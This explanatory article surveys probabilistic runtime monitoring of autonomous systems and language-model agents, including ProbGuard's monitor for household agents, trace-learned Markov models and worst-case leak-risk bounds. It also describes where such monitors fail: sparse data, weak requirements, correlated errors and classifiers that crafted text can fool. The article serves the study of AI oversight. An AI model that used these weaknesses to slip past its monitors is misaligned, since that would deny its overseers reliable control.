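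How much memory a model needs can partly be measured. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from twelve public datasets, including coding agents and web agents. Its states record only the agent's last step, which gives between 7 and 43 states per dataset. Knowing that step removes 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one. The remaining uncertainty may be chance, or it may depend on earlier steps. TraceToChain tests for such dependence by checking whether including the step before last improves the predictions enough to justify estimating more probabilities. A model can pass this test and still fail to capture the effect of a longer history, such as the number of failed fixes.

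These small models are better for describing normal behaviour than for finding rare harm. Cho and colleagues remove most transitions that occur only once in all the logs, to get rid of one-off digressions. This could also remove a transition in which an agent deleted a customer's data, which is the kind a safety analyst most needs to keep.

Changes to the agent cause a different problem, because the old logs come from an earlier version. Suppose an agent failed in 2% of 1,000 runs, and a new prompt raises its failure rate to 10%. After 100 more runs, the pooled estimate is only 2.7%. The developer has to separate the logs by version or give recent runs more weight, and both options leave less data for the estimate.

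Part of the model may still be valid after the agent's language model changes. Cho and colleagues built one set of states and transitions from the runs of four language models on the same customer-service tasks, and it could reproduce the runs of all four. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does. But their test checks only which steps can follow which, and two agents can use the same transitions with very different frequencies. An analyst might therefore keep the states but should count the transitions again.

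### How much of this has anyone tried?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. Only one, ProbGuard, used a probabilistic model. The survey names AgentGuard as the only other example of probabilistic model checking for agents' plans.

That count is too low. When the authors repeated their search, they found ten eligible papers they had missed the first time, including AgentGuard. The survey also doesn't discuss TriCEGAR or TraceToChain. Even with these added, there are only a handful of studies, and most are demonstrations on small or artificial tasks.

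Dantas and colleagues also report that existing verified systems of all kinds handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while fixing a bug in a real software project can take hundreds.

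## How are the estimates used while a system is running?

A probability computed before a mission goes out of date as the system acts. A robot, for example, has used some of its tries, its battery is lower, and its logs may show that an action fails more often than the engineers assumed. Verification at runtime repeats the calculation from the current state. Depending on the result, the system may carry on, change its plan, stop or ask a person for help.

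### From "within k actions" to "within the actions left"

As the mission proceeds, only the query's starting position and number of remaining tries change. At the start of the corridor mission, the query is for the probability of reaching the goal within five tries. After two tries, it is for the probability of reaching the goal within three more from the robot's current position. In the busy corridor, the best plan has an 86.5% chance of success at the start. If the robot is still in the corridor after two careful tries, its chance is 78%, and by the last try it is down to 50%. The backward recursion has already produced all these values, so the robot only has to look them up as long as the model stays the same.

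The crash risk also changes, which can cause confusion about limits. The plan with two careful tries followed by three fast ones has a crash risk of 10.6% at the start. Once the careful tries are over, the risk over the remaining fast tries is 15.6%. With a limit of 12%, the plan would pass the check before the mission and fail it halfway through, although nothing unexpected had happened. The designer therefore has to decide whether the limit covers the whole mission or the risk from each moment onwards.

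Energy budgets work the same way. When the underwater robot of Zhao and colleagues fails to clean a chain, the attempt uses up energy and also raises the estimated failure rate. The checks get quicker during the mission because each chain the robot leaves behind halves the number of plans to compare.

### Observe, update, check, change

If the probabilities have changed, the old values need to be recomputed, not just looked up. Suppose the corridor robot has three tries left and its recent data show that the fast action has become more dangerous, with a 0.4 chance of reaching the goal and a 0.2 chance of a crash. Under the old plan, the robot would make three fast tries, succeeding with probability 0.624 and crashing with probability 0.312. Running the recursion again with the new numbers gives a plan of two careful tries and then a fast one, which succeeds with probability 0.689 and crashes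 with probability 0.126.

*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) proposes building this procedure into software as a permanent loop. The software monitors its own behaviour and its surroundings, updates the probabilities in its model, and runs the model checker to see whether it still meets its requirements. If it doesn't, it uses the model checker again to find a configuration that does, and switches to it.

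Their example is a medical-assistance system that analyses a patient's data and then changes a drug, raises an alarm or does nothing. Outside companies provide the analysis and alarm services, and several companies offer each one. One requirement is that a request for analysis leads to a failed alarm with probability at most 0.005. If the alarm service fails with probability x and the analysis service with probability y, the probability is

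(1 − y) × 0.12 × x

because 12% of completed analyses call for an alarm. With x at 0.04 and y at 0.0015, the result is 0.0048, just within the limit. If the alarm service becomes less reliable, the requirement no longer holds and the software chooses another provider.

The loop can find such a problem before it affects the requirement. Patients can also raise an alarm themselves, using the same service that raises alarms after an analysis. If the patients' alarms start to fail, the updated model shows that alarms after an analysis will also fail too often. Calinescu and colleagues call this a predicted violation, as opposed to a detected one.

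Noise could also easily trigger the loop in this example. The requirement fails once x rises above about 4.17%, only 0.17 percentage points above its starting value. If the software estimated x from only the last 1,000 alarms, it would have about a 40% chance of finding a violation when the true rate was still 4%. It might then keep switching between equally good services. A designer can prevent this by requiring stronger evidence before a switch or by choosing a service that meets the requirement by a wider margin.

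The check has to finish before its answer is out of date. A parametric formula like the one above is quick to re-evaluate. Recomputing only the parts of the model that a change affects can also save time. Calinescu and colleagues report that this can make the check up to 100 times faster. Some robots already run such checks in their control software. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe robots that repeat a multi-objective calculation as their map of the environment changes.

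The loop deals only with cases where software fails its users because the environment no longer matches the assumptions. Updating the probabilities doesn't fix a bug in the program or requirements that don't describe what people want.

### Following an agent through its own model

For belief-desire-intention agents, building the model is the slow part. *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents* (Farrell, Ferrando and Xu, 2025) therefore proposes building the full set of states once, before the agent starts work. A monitor then reads the agent's logs, matches each entry to an event in the model, and updates the model to show how far the agent has got, so that the next query starts from that point.

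An analyst could then see how each decision changes the chance of success. The packing robot, for instance, starts with a 65.6% chance of packing both products under the best order of work. If it wraps the first product successfully, the chance rises to 72.9%. If it then commits to an order in which the other product must spoil, the chance drops to zero immediately, whereas an ordinary monitor would raise the alarm only when the product spoiled.

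Farrell and colleagues describe the method but give no measurements. The method also depends on finding every logged event in the model. Like Fraser and colleagues' simulated drone, a monitor would need a fallback for situations missing from its model.

### A ship that stops in dangerous situations

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to a simulated autonomous ship that meets conditions its designers didn't plan for. The model's states are traffic situations, such as "no vessels of type A, a few of type B, short time to collision". Before the ship sails, tests provide the probabilities of moving from each situation to another or to a failure. During the voyage, the ship updates these probabilities and computes the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations, starting from the current one.

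If this chance is too high, the method finds the situation with the worst result and blocks it by removing every transition out of it in the model, so a run that enters it stays there. On the water, blocking a situation means making an emergency stop. The method repeats this until the requirements hold or it has blocked four situations.

In 20 variants with random disturbances to the probabilities, a ship with a fixed controller always broke at least one requirement. The adaptive method restored compliance with both requirements in 14 of them. But the requirements were very weak. One allowed up to a 95% probability of a near-catastrophic collision within 50 situations, and the other allowed up to a 99% probability of having too little time to react. A ship could therefore meet both and still be more likely than not to have such a collision. The trial shows that the loop can bring a computed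 probability below a limit, but not that the ship would be safe.

The way the method blocks a situation also makes the result look better. It leaves the model with no transitions out of that situation, including to failure, so stopping is perfectly safe by assumption. A real ship that has stopped can still drift or be hit by another vessel.

The 50-situation window moves forward with the ship, so the check limits the collision risk in each window but does not hold the whole voyage to the same limit. Even with a much stricter limit of 5% per window, a voyage of 500 situations could have a collision risk of about 40%. Limiting the risk of the whole voyage would require a total risk budget that shrinks as the ship takes risks.

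### When the monitor cannot see the true state

The examples so far assume that the system's state is known. A landing plane has only its cameras to locate vehicles on the ground, and the cameras make mistakes. Suppose that 10% of the vehicles near a runway are about to cross it, and that the camera system reports movement for 80% of those and for 10% of the rest. After one report of movement, the probability that the vehicle is about to cross is 47%. If half of the crossing vehicles come too close to the plane, the probability that this one will is about 24%.

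The share of vehicles that cross is an estimate. If it could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the risk after the same report is between 15% and 33%. A monitor that sounds an alarm at 30% would sound it if it uses the worst case but not if it uses the single estimate.

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, build monitors that compute the worst-case risk of a safety violation. They model the system as an interval hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose state the monitor can't observe directly and whose probabilities lie within ranges. Given the observations so far, the monitor computes the highest probability, over all values the ranges allow, that the system will break its safety rule within a fixed number of further steps.

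The ranges come from simulated runs. They start almost as wide as possible and narrow as data arrives, but the range for a rarely visited state can stay wide for a long time. The program computes the lowest and highest risk for a set of test observations. Where the two are far apart, it collects more runs from similar situations, to avoid wasting data on states that are already well understood.

In a simulation of one robot watching another, a monitor that used single estimates underestimated the risk in almost half of the test runs, as expected, since an unbiased estimate is too low about half the time. Most of the errors were small. But on a model that Skurka and colleagues designed to include dangerous but rarely visited regions, the same kind of monitor rated some high-risk runs as low-risk. When the interval monitor was wrong, it almost always overestimated the risk, and it did not raise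 many more false alarms than a monitor that used the true model.

It still underestimated some risks when some relevant variables were hidden from the learner. For an airport model with about 10,800 states, every method gave risks far from the true ones, and for a model twice as large, the learning didn't finish within 12 hours. On a model with about 2,200 states, learning took less than two minutes and each risk estimate took 20 milliseconds. That is about eleven times as long as an estimate with single probabilities, but fast enough for many systems.

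### Predicting that an agent will break a rule

ProbGuard applies runtime monitoring to language-model agents and self-driving cars. An expert first writes down what counts as unsafe. For a household agent, the rule might be that it must never be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. This rule has three yes-or-no conditions, called predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether ten minutes have passed. Each combination of answers that can occur is a state.

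The transition probabilities come from counts. In the published example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next on 31 of those occasions, so that transition has a probability of about 17%. Like TraceToChain, ProbGuard can add 1 to the counts, but only for physically possible transitions.

While the agent works, the monitor finds its current state and computes the probability that it will never enter the unsafe state. If this probability is below a chosen threshold, the monitor intervenes. Suppose the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, its probability of staying safe is 0.86, and the threshold is 0.9. The monitor can then halt the agent or add a warning to the language model's prompt, with the rule, the current state and the risky transition. After a warning, the model still chooses what to do next.

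Unlike the 2012 loop and AgentGuard, ProbGuard keeps its chain fixed while the agent runs, so it can compute the answer for every state in advance. A fresh calculation takes 430 milliseconds, but with precomputed answers each check takes less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states. The drawback is that a warning changes how the agent behaves, while the chain still describes an agent that gets no warnings.

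#### Turning a deadline into a countdown

Many traffic rules have deadlines. One requires a car to stop within ten seconds of approaching a stop line at a yellow light. Whether a car that is still moving has broken the rule depends on how long ago it approached the line, so no driving state is unsafe by itself.

ProbGuard handles this by adding a countdown to the state. The countdown is idle until the car approaches a yellow light. It then starts at 100, because the car's software works in steps of a tenth of a second, and falls by one at each step. If the car stops, the countdown returns to idle. If it reaches zero and the car still hasn't stopped, the next step leads to a state called "violation", which the model never leaves. The probability of breaking the rule is now the probability of reaching that state, which an ordinary reachability query can compute. The drawback is that a 100-step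 countdown can multiply the number of states by 103.

Suppose a car that hasn't stopped yet has a 2% chance of stopping at each step. Its chance of obeying the rule falls as the countdown runs:

| Time left on the countdown | Chance of stopping in time |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 87% |
| 5 seconds | 64% |
| 2 seconds | 35% |

A higher threshold gives more time to react but interrupts more runs that would have ended safely. The monitor sounds the alarm with 5.8 seconds left if the threshold is 0.7, and with 1.6 seconds left if it is 0.3. When the earlier alarm sounds, the car still has a 70% chance of stopping without help, so about seven in ten of those alarms are unnecessary, compared with about three in ten of the later ones.

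#### How early were the warnings?

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules, in simulated scenarios known to produce violations. The table gives the average number of seconds between the warning and the violation. The last row gives the false-alarm rate on separate runs that stayed safe:

| Scenario | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
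|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Red light, B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms on safe runs** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, has little practical value because the setting that produced it also flagged every safe run. The column for a threshold of 0.3 is the useful one, with warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead and no false alarms. Even at that threshold, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One came 0.01 seconds before, although the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds to calculate.

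An older tool, REDriver, measures how close a vehicle is to breaking a rule, using quantities such as speed and distance. At its strictest setting, it gave longer warnings than ProbGuard at 0.3 in three scenarios, shorter ones in two and the same in two. Without REDriver's false-alarm rate at that setting, it isn't clear which tool is better. ProbGuard learned a separate chain for each scenario, so the results don't show whether a chain learned in one scenario would work in another.

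#### What did safety cost the household agents?

The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, in simulated homes:

| Response to a low probability | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
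| Warn in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting the agent at a threshold of 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten, down from six in ten without a monitor. Warning it at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. Warnings also beat halting at 0.5 on both measures, so halting at 0.5 isn't on the Pareto frontier.

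Moving from no monitor to warnings loses about 0.4 completed tasks for each unsafe run avoided. Moving from warnings to halting at 0.9 loses more than three for each additional unsafe run avoided. That loss may be acceptable if an unsafe run could burn the house down, but not if it means putting a cup in the wrong cupboard.

Without a monitor, nearly every run ended in either a completed task or unsafe behaviour. With warnings, about 38% of runs ended in neither. The agent avoided many of the dangers but often failed to find another way to complete the task.

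#### Thirty runs are not many

ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 runs, for both driving scenarios and household tasks. It reports that a guarantee for the driving chains would need between 185 and 1,016 runs, and it presents its results as a test of usefulness rather than a certified estimate. Even that guarantee would allow an error of ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Simply counting safe outcomes in 30 complete runs would allow an error of about 25 points at the same confidence level, so a computed 0.86 can't be reliably distinguished from the 0.9 threshold.

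For cars, adding 1 to the count of every possible transition raises the number of runs needed for a guarantee to an impractical level. This happens because a car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, so the small probabilities of leaving it have a huge effect on the result. The authors therefore used the raw frequencies for driving, which lowers the number of runs but gives transitions missing from the logs a probability of zero. The authors also note that more runs cannot correct for predicates that leave out something important about the agent's history.

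### When errors are not independent

A monitor can also check a single action just before the agent takes it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to email a file to an outside company. To make the file, the agent ran document A through a redaction tool to remove confidential details and combined the result with document B. According to a classifier, A is confidential with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

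If these events are independent, confidential text from A survives with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file contains something confidential with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the tool may fail on the kind of text that A contains, in which case confidential text from A survives with probability 0.1. In the worst case, B is confidential only when A's confidential text has not survived, so the two risks never overlap and add up to 0.3. A company that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would allow the email under the first calculation and block it under the second.

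The gap can be much larger. Suppose the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one document. Treating the runs as independent gives a failure probability of 1%. But if the tool misses a name because it doesn't recognise it, the second run will miss the name too, so the true probability is still 10%, the same as for one run.

To find the highest possible risk exactly, a program has to consider every combination of true and false facts, about a trillion combinations for 40 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, which takes 861 numbers. They prove that the resulting bound is never below the exact worst case, though it may be above it.

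They tested the method on recorded sequences of shell commands and tool calls, with randomly chosen probabilities for the classifiers and the redaction tool. With a risk limit of 20%, it blocked every shell-command sequence whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and no others. Simulation that assumed independent errors caught only 60% of those sequences. The new method took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per sequence. The tests excluded larger cases because computing the exact answer for comparison was too slow. The tests also measured agreement with the worst case, not with actual leaks, so the 40% of sequences that simulation missed could exceed the limit under some pattern of errors but would not necessarily do so.

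Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If several files tend to be confidential together, the chance that at least one is confidential is lower than if they were independent. When the test used such a pattern for all the files, about 40% of the sequences that the simulation blocked were within the 20% limit. The new method can account for known patterns, and only about 2% of its blocks were unnecessary.

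The guarantee depends on Solko-Breslin and colleagues' assumption that an attacker can't make the redaction tool or the classifier fail more often than it did in testing. An attacker who can write text designed to fool the classifier breaks this assumption, and the computed bound may then be too low.

Long tasks are a problem even without an attacker. If an agent merges 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being confidential, the worst-case bound on the merged file's risk is 100%, because the 50 risks might never overlap. The risk would be 64% if the files were independent and 2% if they were always confidential together. Under the worst-case bound, an agent that reads many files will eventually reach almost any limit, and the monitor will block it or keep asking a person for approval unless somebody can specify how the risks are related.
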